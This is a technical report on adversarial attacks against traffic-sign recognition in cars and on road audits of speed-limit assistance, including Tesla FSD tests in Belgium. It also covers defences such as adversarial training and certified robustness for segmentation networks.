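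Cars 2, 3 and 4 still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds in all three runs, whereas ordinary tracking software typically keeps a detection for less than three seconds. Car 1 showed no spatial memorization. When the sign was a speed limit, the number appeared on the display as the car passed the spot where the sign had been. When it was a stop sign, the symbol stayed on Car 2's display until the car had passed that spot.

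Maps can't explain the result, because no map contains a temporary sign on the roof of a parking structure.

Spatial memorization makes a real sign harder to hide, but it makes an appearing attack easier, because the system stores a false sign after detecting it only once. This may help explain why a few frames on a billboard were enough in the tests by Nassi and colleagues, although those tests used different systems.

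### Success over a whole approach

The effect of memory can be calculated. Let d be the distance at which the system first detects an unaltered sign, v the car's speed and t the time the system needs to detect and store a sign. The car travels a distance of vt in that time, so the approach has

m = d / (vt)

segments, each of which gives the system one chance to store the sign. Suppose an attack succeeds with the same probability x in each segment, independently of the others. To hide a real sign, it has to succeed in all of them:

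P(hiding) = x^m

An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every segment, which has a probability of (1 − x)^m, so

P(appearing) = 1 − (1 − x)^m

With five segments and x = 0.5, hiding succeeds with a probability of 0.5^5, or 3.1%, and appearing with 1 − 0.5^5, or 96.9%.

| Success rate in each segment | Hiding over five segments | Appearing over five segments |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 41.0% |
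| 50% | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 90% | 59.0% | 99.999% |

In practice, the success rate changes with distance. If researchers have measured it in n equal distance ranges, with a rate f(i) in range i, each range contains m/n memory segments. The formula for hiding then becomes

P(hiding) = Π f(i)^(m/n)

where Π means that the rates for all ranges are multiplied together. Wang and colleagues applied this to printed stop-sign attacks that they measured outdoors at up to 30 meters. These were white-box attacks.

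| Attack | Detector | Lowest rate in any 5-meter range | Average over all ranges | Whole approach, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLO v2 | 10.0% (5 to 10 m) | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| Zhao's group | YOLO v3 | 56.6% (5 to 10 m) | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| Jia's group | YOLO v5 | 3.1% (15 to 20 m) | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP2 hid the sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 meters, which raised its average success rate across all frames and obscured its weakness at close range. Between 5 and 10 meters, the detector found the sign in 90% of frames, so a system that remembers detections from earlier frames would rarely miss it.

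Memory also changes which kind of attack looks more dangerous. Zhao's group developed a hiding attack and an appearing attack. The hiding attack succeeded about three times as often when measured by frames in the white-box test, but the appearing attack succeeded more often over a whole approach, at 87.6% against 45.1%. When Wang and colleagues tried the same attacks on six other detectors, the figures were 64.2% for appearing and 12.4% for hiding.

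They did not test how memory affects misreadings such as the 85 in the McAfee test. An attack has to succeed at long range if the system keeps its first reading of a speed sign, but only close to the sign if later readings replace earlier ones. In the night tests by Jia's group, attempts to make a 40 sign read as 60 almost always failed within 10 meters, so a car that kept its latest reading would probably have ended up with the correct limit.

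### How far the calculation can be trusted

The formulas treat the segments as independent, but they all share the same pattern, print and sunlight. Suppose x is 90% on half of all approaches and 10% on the other half, perhaps because of the angle of the sun. The average is still 50%, but the probability of hiding over five segments rises from 3.1% to 29.5%, and the probability of appearing falls from 96.9% to 70.5%. If the outcome were identical in every segment, both probabilities would be 50%.

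Correlation can narrow the gap, but hiding can't become easier than appearing at equal success rates, because an attack that succeeds in every segment also succeeds in at least one. RP2's low result doesn't depend on independence either, because a pattern can't hide a sign over the whole approach more often than it does in its worst range. RP2 can therefore hide the sign at most 10% of the time, provided the system can store the sign within that 5-meter range, which a car covers in about 0.4 seconds at 30 mph.

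That condition matters because nobody outside the manufacturers knows how quickly the cars store a sign. The shortest display time in the memory test was one second, so Wang and colleagues averaged their results over storage times from 0.05 to 1 second and over three speeds from 25 to 35 mph. At 30 mph, the formula gives RP2 a success rate of roughly 15% if storage takes one second but only 2% if it takes half a second. The 6.6% is an average over these assumed storage times and speeds and was not measured on a car.

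The formula also ignores when the system detects the sign. This hardly matters for a speed limit, which applies only after the sign, but it can matter a great deal for a stop sign. A car at 30 mph needs about 13 meters to stop under hard braking, even with no reaction time. If RP2 hides the sign until the car is 8 meters away, the attack has failed by this measure, but a driver or automated system that relied on the detection would drive past the stop line.

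The tests on the cars have a similar problem with speed. The researchers approached the sign slowly for safety, which gave the cars far more chances to detect it. The last 50 meters take 22 seconds at 5 mph, but just over three at 35 mph. If a hiding attack has a 90% chance of success in each one-second segment, the formula gives it a 9% chance of lasting the whole distance at 5 mph and a 71% chance at 35 mph. Some of the 28 failed combinations might therefore succeed at ordinary speeds.

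The success rates are also uncertain because each combination was tested only three times. At the 95% confidence level, an attack that succeeded in all three runs could have a true success rate as low as 29%, and one that failed in all three could have a rate as high as 71%. Wang and colleagues explain that testing 14 signs three times each took more than two hours per car, and that many more runs would have meant comparing results from different light. The overall finding that these attacks rarely transferred to the cars is better supported than the result for any single combination.

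Memory can't be the only reason the patterns failed, because Car 1 had none and still displayed the stop sign in every run. On that car, either the patterns didn't transfer or some other part of the system compensated.

### A false sign with a reported 97% success rate

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, a November 2025 paper that shares two researchers with the four-car study, reports far more success on production cars. Its method, DiffSign, is an appearing attack. It uses an image generator to make pictures that look like logos or graffiti but that a detector identifies as a traffic sign.

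The researchers tested the pictures on two cars from leading brands. They tried to make the cars report a 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" sign, with the picture either straight ahead or to the side. They drove past ten times in each scenario on a sunny afternoon, and someone in the back seat watched the displays. A run counted as a success if the false sign appeared on a display. Between runs, they moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear, so a sign stored in one run couldn't be counted in the next.

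The paper reports an overall success rate of 97%, but not the number of runs or the results for each scenario. If 39 of 40 runs succeeded (97.5%), the true rate could be as low as 87%. If 29 of 30 did (96.7%), it could be as low as 83%. The account of the car test also doesn't mention an ordinary logo or graffiti as a control, so it's unclear how often these cars would report a sign when they passed an unaltered picture of similar shape and color.

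The 97% can't be compared directly with the 6.67% from the four-car study. With five independent memory segments, an appearing attack reaches 97% if it has about a 50% chance of success in each segment, while a hiding attack would need a 99.4% chance in each. The researchers don't report whether these two cars had spatial memorization, but any system that keeps a sign on the display after one detection would have a similar effect.

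DiffSign also seems to transfer better than older appearing attacks. In image tests on eight detectors, it succeeded 82.7% of the time on average. The appearing attack by Zhao's group averaged 17.0%. It reached 98.6% on the detector used to compute it but less than 5% on most of the others. The two car results could therefore differ because of the type of attack, its transfer between models or the choice of cars. Testing both attacks on the same cars would help separate these causes.

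The pictures were somewhat conspicuous. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought they showed a real sign, and 41% thought such an image was likely to appear in daily life. Most drivers would probably not mistake the pictures for signs, but many might find them odd.

The test on the two production cars measured only what appeared on their displays. The paper also reports that DiffSign caused unnecessary stops in all ten runs, while the older attacks caused none, but those runs used a research driving system in the CARLA simulator. The Teslas in the McAfee test set their speed from the sign once the driver had engaged cruise control, and in a car that does this, a false 5 km/h limit could cause sudden braking.

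## Audits of cars in ordinary traffic

An audit records how often a car shows the right speed limit on ordinary roads, whatever signs, weather and map errors it meets, whereas an attack trial puts a chosen sign in front of the car. Two audits published in 2026, one British and one Belgian, tested cars on sale in Europe. Their results are easier to judge alongside the European rule for intelligent speed assistance (ISA), which prescribes its own road test.

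### The European rule

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) allows manufacturers to obtain the speed limit from a camera, a digital map, signals sent by the road infrastructure, or a combination of these. The recitals, which explain the purpose of the rule, state that the number on a real sign should always take precedence over any other information in the car. They also describe a combination of camera, satellite positioning and up-to-date maps as the most reliable design.

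A car has to pass a test with speed limit signs that are missing from its map. Inspectors choose at least three different signs with numbers, including an electronic one, and the car must display each limit no later than two seconds after passing the sign. At 50 km/h, the car travels 28 meters in that time. The test shows that the system can pick up a new limit, but not that it will still display the limit a minute later.

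A longer drive checks that. The car travels 400 km on public roads, with at least a quarter of the distance in towns, a quarter on rural roads and a quarter on motorways or similar roads. At least 15% of the drive takes place in the dark. The score is

TP_D = d(correct) / d(total) × 100%

where d(correct) is the distance over which the system had the right limit. The car needs 90% overall and 80% on each type of road. If 100 of the 400 km are in towns, it may have the wrong limit for 20 of them and still pass, provided it is right on 280 of the other 300 km.

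The requirements apply only to unobstructed signs in good condition, and they exclude direct blinding sunlight, fog, heavy rain and snow. The recitals state that signs may be missing, vandalized or manipulated, so they call ISA a "best-effort" aid and hold the driver responsible for the speed. A car can therefore gain approval without being tested on altered signs.

### One drive, two scores

In June 2026, Thatcham Research, a British research center funded by motor insurers, compared this way of scoring with another. Its staff drove an MG ZS, a Tesla Model Y and a BMW i5 for more than three weeks, covering just over 4,500 miles of varied roads in total, according to Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*. If the three cars shared the distance equally, each covered about six times the distance of the official test. Thatcham calculated the share of the distance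 with the correct limit displayed, as the European rule does, and also recorded whether the car showed the correct limit each time the limit changed.

| Car | Correct by distance | Correct by change of limit | Length of an average error, as a share of the distance between changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% | 34% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% | about 11% |
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% | 17% |

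The last column follows from the other two. Let E be the share of changes that the car gets wrong, w the average distance for which the wrong limit then stays on the display, and L the average distance between changes. If every error begins at a change of limit, then

share of distance with a wrong limit = E × w / L

On a 100 km drive with 50 speed limit changes, the average distance between changes, L, is 2 km. A car that gets 10 changes wrong and corrects itself after 200 meters each time shows the wrong limit for a total of 2 km. It scores 98% by distance and 80% by change, close to the Tesla's result. If each error lasted until the next change, the car would show the wrong limit for 20 km and score 80% on both measures. The distance-based error rate divided by the change-based error rate equals w/L, where w is the average distance an error lasts. For the MG, this ratio is 8.7 / 25.7,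 or 34%.

A low w/L can mean that the car soon corrected itself, or that it failed mainly on short stretches, such as a 20 mph zone outside a school, and was wrong throughout them. Such a zone barely affects the distance score, although the limit probably matters more there than on a long stretch of open road. The score by change does not distinguish a limit that appears a few seconds late from one that never appears.

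Neither score measures the size of the errors. Yousif Al-Ani, Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance, told Auto Express that when the Tesla was wrong, it was usually 10 mph too high or too low. The BMW made the fewest errors, but he said they were much larger than the Tesla's. He suggested a minimum score of 90% by change of limit, which only the BMW would have reached.

All three cars at times displayed limits that don't exist on British public roads. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* lists several instances of 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. Some of the low numbers may have been correct readings of signs on private land beside the road, but that is a guess. Either way, the systems had no rule against unusual limits, or had one too weak to stop them. A prior for legal limits would have helped, just as it would have favored 35 over 85 in the taped-sign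 test.

Combining speed limits from maps with camera readings didn't prevent errors. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test program, notes that the hybrid version of the MG ZS uses both, and the ZS came last in the audit. Al-Ani blamed some of the Tesla's errors on poorer map data in the countryside and others on electronic signs made of light-emitting diodes (LEDs).

### Why a camera can miss an LED sign

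As mentioned earlier, a camera with a short exposure may take its picture between two flashes of an LED sign. Suppose the diodes flash f times a second and are lit for a share d of each cycle, and the camera exposes each row of its image for e seconds. The row records no light from the sign if its whole exposure falls in the dark part of a cycle. For a random starting moment, the probability of this is

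P(dark) = 1 − d − e × f

as long as the exposure is shorter than the dark part. With illustrative values of 100 flashes a second, diodes lit for 20% of the time and an exposure of one millisecond, the result is 1 − 0.2 − 0.1, or 70%. An exposure of eight milliseconds would always catch some light. But a camera in bright daylight needs a short exposure, or the rest of the picture turns white.

The rolling shutter adds a second problem. If each row starts 0.02 milliseconds after the one above, the camera scans a sign 26 pixels high in about half a millisecond, and the sign usually appears entirely lit or entirely dark. When the sign is closer and 132 pixels high, the scan takes about 2.6 milliseconds. The boundary between lit and dark rows can then cut through the digits, and an 8 missing its lower half is easy to mistake for another number.

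More frames don't always help. At 20 frames a second, exactly five flashes pass between frames, so every frame captures the diodes at the same point in their cycle, and a sign that is dark in one frame stays dark in the following ones. At 17 frames a second, the timing shifts by about an eighth of a cycle per frame, so the sign disappears for about six frames, then appears for two or three. Software that waits for a long run of matching frames would miss the sign, even though the driver sees a steady number.

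Flicker is a likely reason for the Tesla's trouble with LED signs, but Thatcham's scores can't confirm it. Most maps also lack variable limits, so a car that relied heavily on its map would do badly on the same signs. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of the company's safety evidence for European regulators, reports a much better result. On fixed routes through six European cities, FSD, the company's driver-assistance system, passed 3,471 of 3,539 tests with digital speed signs (98.1%). However, a test counted as a pass if the safety driver did not intervene, and a driver may well let the car continue when its display shows the wrong number. Nearly half of the 68 failures came from one group of 248 daytime tests, so the difficulty may depend on the type of sign in a particular city.

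### Thirty on the sign, fifty on the display

The Belgian audit examined Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches. Johanna.be, an association that campaigns for pedestrian and cyclist safety, published the results in September 2026. Its *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026) summarizes the study, and Auto.cz's *Letní test FSD v Belgii ukázal problémy s dodržováním rychlostního limitu* gives many of the technical details.

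The testers drove one new Model 3 for about 400 km over three days in July, on dry roads. They selected 29 stretches in the Brussels region with a 30 km/h limit and drove some of them more than once, for 59 passes in total. FSD exceeded the limit on 16 of the 29 stretches (55%). On about 90% of them, the car displayed a wrong limit.

According to Auto.cz, the often-quoted speed of 44 km/h is the average of the highest speeds the testers noted for FSD on each stretch. The Brussels Times and other outlets call it the car's average speed where it broke the limit. Johanna.be cites the World Health Organization for the claim that a pedestrian is almost six times as likely to die when hit at 44 km/h as at 30. That comparison applies to a collision at peak speed, before the car has braked.

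The car also exceeded the 20 km/h limit in 5 of 12 residential zones, with peak speeds averaging about 26 km/h. It did not display the correct limit of 30 km/h on any of the six cycle streets tested, and it repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists there, which Belgian law forbids on such streets. However, the testers found that it treated pedestrians and cyclists cautiously and often gave way to them.

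Johanna.be campaigns for slower traffic, so it had an interest in the result, and it chose the stretches itself. Even if they had been a random sample of Brussels streets, 16 out of 29 would be compatible with a true share from about 36% to 74%. One car with one software version also can't represent all Teslas. But the association published videos of some failures, and its testers drove the same routes in a Citroën C3 with conventional sign recognition. Autoblog.nl's *Tesla FSD rijdt continu te hard in België* reports that the Citroën recognized every sign and consistently showed 30, so unclear or hidden signs are unlikely to explain the Tesla's failures.

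The Tesla had often read the signs correctly too. In many cases its screen briefly showed the 30 sign. A few seconds later, without passing another sign, the car displayed a limit of 50 and chose its speed accordingly. The testers had set the permitted margin above the limit to zero and switched off the function that adapts the maximum speed to other traffic, so neither setting explains the speeding.

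### Whether a prior overrode the reading

In those cases the 30 appeared on the screen, so an expectation about digits can't have changed the reading. If a prior was responsible, it acted afterwards, when the software decided which limit applied, as in the earlier example where an outdated map outweighed a correctly read new limit.

A map is a plausible source of the 50. FSD identifies speed limits from both cameras and map data, according to GoAuto (2026), and the usual limit in Belgian towns outside Brussels is 50. But the Brussels-Capital Region's *Brussels, City 30* explains that 30 is the general rule in Brussels, with 50 as an exception. A prior based on how common each limit is there would have favored the 30 on the sign. To produce 50, the software would have needed old map data or a default from the rest of the country.

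Another possible explanation is that the software reads the number correctly but misunderstands how far the limit extends, which would require no prior against 30. An ordinary speed limit usually stops applying at a junction, but a "Zone 30" limit does not. If the software treated the zone sign as an ordinary one, it would return to the town default too early. Limits that depend on the time of day are similarly difficult because the number alone isn't enough. The University of Queensland (2026) mentions trouble with school zones in an account of 100 days with FSD on the road.

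Recording where and when the display changes could help distinguish these explanations. A change at junctions would point to a misunderstood zone, and a change at the boundary between two map segments would point to the map. If the 30 always disappeared after the same number of seconds, a timer would be more likely. Testers could also compare streets that the car's map lists as 30 with streets that it lists as 50. The software is closed, and for now the evidence shows only that something after the reading step replaced a correct limit with a wrong one.

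The display was wrong on about 26 stretches and the car drove too fast on 16, so on at least about ten it kept to 30 even though the displayed limit was wrong. Other traffic may have held it back. Tesla also says that FSD drives using a neural network that imitates human drivers, and such a network may slow down on a narrow street whatever the display shows.

### Tesla's figures and the regulators' replies

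Tesla did not answer questions about the Belgian test from Reuters, whose report appears in Claims Journal as *Tesla’s Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026). Earlier in September, however, Tesla had published the safety evidence mentioned above, which includes a study of 708 random samples of European driving in which FSD exceeded the detected speed limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, the car was no faster than the median of the surrounding traffic.

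This compares the car with other drivers, who may be speeding themselves, rather than with the legal limit. In Brussels, FSD typically registered the limit as 50 and its speed peaked at 44, so it never exceeded the limit it had registered. If "detected" means that limit, the study's selection of samples would have excluded the kind of failure that Johanna.be describes.

In the company's street tests, FSD passed 196 of 199 tests in "living streets", the residential zones where it broke the speed limit in 5 of 12 cases in Belgium. A car passes unless the safety driver considers it necessary to step in, so one doing 26 km/h in a 20 km/h zone can pass. The drivers repeated the same six routes 611 times in total, so the 199 tests may represent only a few streets.

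Tesla also claims 4.1 times fewer crashes with FSD than with manual driving, based on 100 million km in the European Union (*Tesla veröffentlicht FSD-Sicherheitsdaten für Europa*, 2026). In its evidence for regulators, Tesla concedes that the fleet comparisons don't control for traffic density, weather or time of day. Even a sound crash comparison wouldn't measure how often the car has the right speed limit.

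The Dutch vehicle authority RDW, which had provisionally approved FSD in April, replied that it would consider the Belgian report as part of its monitoring. A spokesperson for the Flemish transport ministry called FSD "a learning system" and stressed that the driver remains fully responsible, according to Claims Journal. However, a driver who relies on the car's display for the speed limit, and sees 50, has less reason to intervene.

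Several governments were already concerned about speed. Tesla had asked for an exemption that would let FSD exceed the detected limit to keep up with traffic. Lautier reports in *Le FSD de Tesla éviterait trois accidents sur quatre !* that France refused to recognize the Dutch approval in July, objecting that the car could select a speed of 70 km/h where the limit was 50. Tesla later cut the permitted margin from 50% to 10%, Cook reports in *Tesla's driver-assist system wins provisional approval ahead of EU-wide vote*. If the margin is added to the limit the car is using, a car that mistakes a 30 km/h zone for a 50 km/h zone could still drive at 55 km/h.

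The EU vote that many expected on 6 October 2026 did not take place. Loupia's *Tesla repousse encore l'arrivée de son FSD dans l'Union européenne* (2026) reported that the committee had set aside only 25 minutes for further discussion. The committee then planned to discuss the matter on 1 December but moved the meeting to 15 December, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) and *EU verschiebt Beratungen über Zulassung von Teslas Fahrassistenzsystem* (2026). By then about a dozen countries had followed the Dutch approval, and Tesla had renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population, and a rejection would cancel the national approvals. On 1 December, the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026) described a vote on 15 December as only a possibility.

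### Glare, fog and dust

Neither audit was designed to measure what happens when visibility is very poor for the camera. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation of FSD in October 2024 after four reported crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The agency set out to examine whether the system can detect that visibility is too poor and respond appropriately. Opening an investigation doesn't establish a defect, and no failure rate can be calculated from the four crashes without knowing how far FSD drove in such conditions.

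Tesla warns in its user manual that rain, snow, direct sun and fog "can significantly degrade performance". Yet its fixed-route tests showed that rain had almost no effect on how its cars responded to digital speed signs, with 305 of 308 passed. Those tests again count interventions, and rain that leaves a nearby sign readable is a much milder problem than low sun shining straight into the lens.

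The European rule requires an intelligent speed assistance (ISA) system to warn the driver when it detects that something is blocking its sensor, but exempts temporary causes such as sun glare. A car may therefore miss a sign against a low sun without warning the driver, and its approval test need not include that situation.

### Frequency and cause

An attack trial can show that altering a sign caused a misreading, but not how often drivers will meet such a sign. Thatcham's audit found errors at between a tenth and a quarter of all speed limit changes. But its scores combine missed signs, misread digits, old maps and wrong decisions about which sign applies, so they don't show what caused each error.

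Audits are also a poor way to find rare dangers. If one sign in 10,000 carried an alteration that fools a car, a car driven past 1,000 signs would have less than a 10% chance of passing one. A car can therefore score well in an audit and still be seriously vulnerable to deliberate attacks. The cars that resisted printed patches on a parking structure could also still show the wrong speed limit on an ordinary street.

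The Belgian testers came closer to finding a cause than most audits do because they also had a second car that read the same signs and a screen that showed both the detected sign and the limit applied. A larger audit could collect the same evidence at every change of limit, along with the type of sign, the weather and the limit stored in the map. With enough drives, testers could compare LED signs with printed ones on roads where the map was correct and see how much of the error remained.

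## Making the networks themselves more robust

Developers can reduce a network's errors on altered scenes by changing how they train or run it. Each method protects against a particular kind of change, and most reduce accuracy on ordinary images, increase computing time, or do both.

### Training on degraded images

The simplest method is to add altered copies of the training images and keep the labels. According to Houben and colleagues, common alterations include rotating, cropping and shearing an image, changing its brightness, contrast or tint, and blurring it. Random erasing blanks out part of the image so that the network learns to cope with partly hidden objects. Some alterations are unsuitable for signs because they change the meaning. A mirrored "turn right" sign means "turn left", so it can't keep its old label.

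Developers can also use generative networks to produce new images or transfer a photograph to another style. They could then add snow scenes to the training data without waiting for snow, but a network trained on synthetic images may do worse on real ones. Houben and colleagues count adapting from synthetic to real images among the field's core challenges.

A network trained on one level of degradation may still fail at a higher level. In *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021) trained a network on Cityscapes images with random noise that had a standard deviation of 0.25, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. This training reduced the mIoU at full resolution from 81% to 57%. They then made 100 noisy copies of each test image and combined the network's predictions for each pixel by vote.

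| Noise in the test images | Full resolution | Half resolution | Quarter resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, as in training | 59% | 54% | 43% |
| 0.33 | 43% | 54% | 44% |
| 0.50 | 6% | 54% | 43% |

At full resolution, the network almost completely failed when the noise was twice as strong as in training. Halving the image's resolution beforehand averages neighboring pixels and removes much of the noise, so the half-resolution score stayed at 54%. However, it also leaves the example sign at 50 meters only 13 pixels wide. Although noise differs from weather, the result is a good reason to test networks in heavy rain as well if they were trained on light simulated rain.

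### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training replaces random alterations with the most harmful ones the training program can find:

minimize over w: E[max L(x + δ, y; w)], with |δ(j)| ≤ ε for every color value j

Here w stands for the network's weights, x for a training image and y for its correct labels. The program first searches for the perturbation δ that raises the loss most, then changes the weights to lower the loss on that perturbed image. With a k-step search, training takes about k + 1 times as much computation as usual.

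Croce and colleagues found that segmentation networks need more search steps and longer training than image classifiers. To reduce the computation, they started from an encoder that other researchers had already trained adversarially to classify photographs, and randomly initialized only the decoder. The table shows the mIoU of one such network on Pascal VOC, the dataset of everyday photographs, under their attack ensemble SEA. It measures computation as the number of passes through the training images multiplied by k + 1.

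| Initial encoder | Search steps | Cost | No attack | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 150 | 77.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Robust | 2 | 150 | 75.9% | 60.8% | 21.0% | 2.4% |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 73.1% | 59.0% | 28.2% | 4.7% |
| Robust | 5 | 300 | 75.2% | 64.9% | 34.6% | 5.5% |
| Ordinary | 5 | 1,800 | 75.5% | 64.8% | 35.1% | 5.1% |

With five steps, the robust encoder achieved about the same result as the ordinary one with a sixth of the computation, not counting the encoder's original training. Without adversarial training, the same network scored 77.2% on unaltered images, about two points more than with it, but 0.6% under a perturbation of only 1/255.

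The researchers trained the networks for perturbations of up to 4/255, and the protection weakened quickly beyond that limit. It was also weaker on ADE20K, which has 150 classes. An attack at 4/255 reduced the share of correctly labeled pixels there from 70.5% to 55.5%, and the mIoU from 31.7% to 17.2%. The mIoU gives every class equal weight, so its larger relative drop suggests that small or rare classes lost the most. This is worrying for traffic signs, although neither dataset consists of road scenes.

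The better attack losses described earlier did not improve the training. They reduce the influence of pixels that the network already misclassifies, but training has to correct those errors.

### Voting over noisy copies

Certified robustness is a guarantee against every attack within a stated limit, including new ones. Fischer and colleagues get this guarantee from randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and counts the labels the network gives each pixel.

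Suppose the network would give a pixel the same label in more than a share τ of all possible noisy copies. A small change to the original image shifts the range of noisy copies only slightly, so that label must keep its majority. The guarantee holds for any change whose total size is at most

R = σ Φ⁻¹(τ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, R is 0.25 × 0.674, or 0.17. The total size is the square root of the sum of all squared changes in color values.

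The system can't try every noisy copy, so it estimates the share from a sample. It uses ten copies to find each pixel's most common label, then 100 new ones to test whether that label's true share exceeds τ. If the evidence is too weak, it leaves the pixel unlabeled.

If two million pixels are tested at once with an error probability of α = 0.001 per test, about 2,100 of them could receive a false certificate. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing α by the number of pixels. For a single pixel, 89 matching labels out of 100 would be enough, but the correction for a whole Cityscapes image raises the threshold to 98. A pixel that the network labels "traffic sign" in 92 copies would be certified if tested alone but remain unlabeled in the full image.

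Fischer and colleagues use the Holm correction, which is less strict than Bonferroni. It sorts the tests by p-value, where a smaller value means stronger evidence, and compares the smallest with α/N, the next with α/(N − 1) and so on until one fails. With four pixels, α = 0.04 and p-values of 0.005, 0.012, 0.018 and 0.3, Bonferroni certifies only the first pixel, while Holm certifies the first three. Both corrections keep the probability of any false certificate in the image below α.

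At full resolution, the smoothed network labeled 88% of pixels correctly and reached 59% mIoU, compared with 97% and 81% for an ordinary network. It abstained on 11% of pixels, mostly at the boundaries between classes. Abstaining there affects small signs most. If the system abstained within two pixels of every edge, a round sign 26 pixels across would lose 28% of its area, and one 13 pixels across would lose 52%.

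The certified changes are also tiny. A total change of 0.17, spread evenly over the roughly 550 pixels of the example sign at 50 meters, allows each color value to move by about one step out of 255. A strip of black tape changes the pixels it covers far more than that, so the certificate does not apply to tape or stickers.

Raising τ to 0.95 increases R to 0.41 at the same noise level, but at least 419 copies are then needed for a convincing result, even if they all agree. Fischer and colleagues used 500, which took 229 seconds per image at quarter resolution. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) builds on their procedure, and *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) compares another kind of probabilistic guarantee with smoothing on Cityscapes.

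### A guarantee from one run

Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, avoid sampling by limiting how strongly the network can react to any change. A network is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. The researchers constrain every layer during training so that they know L in advance. The smallest change that could alter a correct pixel's label is then at least

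R = M / (√2 × L)

where M is the gap between the pixel's highest and second-highest class scores.

An attacker has to divide a limited total change ε among all pixels. Altering a pixel's label uses at least R² of the limit ε², so the worst case is an attack that alters the pixels with the smallest R first. For example, if five pixels have R values of 0.02, 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 and 0.20, and ε is 0.1, altering the first three labels uses at least 0.0004 + 0.0025 + 0.0049 = 0.0078, which is within the limit of 0.01. The fourth would use at least another 0.0081 and exceed the limit, so no attack of this size can change more than three labels.

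Massena and colleagues compared this method with the smoothing method from Fischer's group on Cityscapes images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Each percentage is the share of pixels guaranteed to be labeled correctly.

| Permitted change | Lipschitz network, one run | Smoothing, 60 runs | Smoothing with more runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81.8% | 53.5% | 83.1% (80 runs) |
| 0.17 | 77.3% | 38.9% | 84.8% (120 runs) |

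The Lipschitz network took about 0.1 seconds per image, while smoothing took around a minute. With enough runs, smoothing still gave the better guarantee. The network could not be a transformer because standard attention layers are not Lipschitz.

Even with a guarantee of 81.8%, the network could miss every traffic sign, since signs cover only about half a percent of the pixels. The method can also certify a single class, but Massena and colleagues did this for polyps in medical images, not for signs. With a permitted change of 0.1, they could guarantee only that the network would miss no more than 61.2% of the polyp pixels. At 0.3, this bound rose to 87.1%.

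### Hiding the patch from most of the votes

A printed patch can change pixels by any amount, but only within a limited area. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) describes Demasked Smoothing, a defence that uses this limit and has two modes.

The recovery mode is meant to produce the right label despite the patch. The software divides the image into vertical strips as wide as the largest patch it should withstand. It then makes five copies, each showing every fifth strip and hiding the others. One network fills in the hidden strips, and an ordinary segmentation network then labels all five copies. Each pixel gets its most common label across the copies.

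A patch no wider than a strip can touch at most two neighboring strips, which appear in two different copies. The other three copies hide the patch completely, so it can't change their votes. The table shows two pixels before and after someone adds a patch over strips 3 and 4.

| Scene | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Copy 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel A, no patch | road | road | road | road | road | road (certified) |
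| Pixel A, with patch | road | road | wall | wall | road | road |
| Pixel B, no patch | road | road | road | road | wall | road (not certified) |
| Pixel B, with patch | road | road | wall | wall | wall | wall |

The software certifies a pixel only if all copies agree. If a patch can affect T copies, the method needs at least 2T + 1 copies so that the unaffected ones are still a majority.

This works much better for roads than for signs. For a square patch covering 0.5% of a Cityscapes image, the strips would be about 102 pixels wide. A 26-pixel sign within one strip would be visible in only one copy. In the other four, the labels would be for whatever the second network had filled in there. Unless that was also a sign, the vote would remove the real sign from the label map even without an attack.

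The detection mode keeps the original label map and raises an alarm where the map may be wrong. It hides one strip of the image at a time, placing the strips so that at least one completely covers any permitted patch. A pixel passes if all the resulting labels match its original label. If a patch has changed a certified pixel's label, the pixel fails this check because the copy with the patch hidden still gives the old label.

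Wide, overlapping strips reduce the number of copies needed. For a patch 145 pixels wide in an image 2,048 pixels wide, strips as wide as the patch would require 1,904 copies, but strips 290 pixels wide require only 14.

The table shows results for a transformer-based network on ADE20K. Certified recall is the share of a class's pixels certified with the correct label, averaged over classes. "Large classes" are those, such as road and sky, that on average fill more than a fifth of each image they appear in.

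| Mode | Patch size | mIoU without attack | Correct and certified pixels | Certified recall, all classes | Certified recall, large classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1% of the image | 53.1% | 63.6% | 32.6% | 57.3% |
| Recovery | 0.5% of the image | 24.9% | 46.2% | 13.0% | 41.3% |

Recovery cut the ordinary mIoU of 53.1% by more than half. Detection did not reduce accuracy, but it falsely flagged 20% of the correctly labeled pixels in unaltered images. Detection's certified scores remained high for patches covering up to 5% of the image, while the recovery scores fell steadily as the patch grew to 2%.

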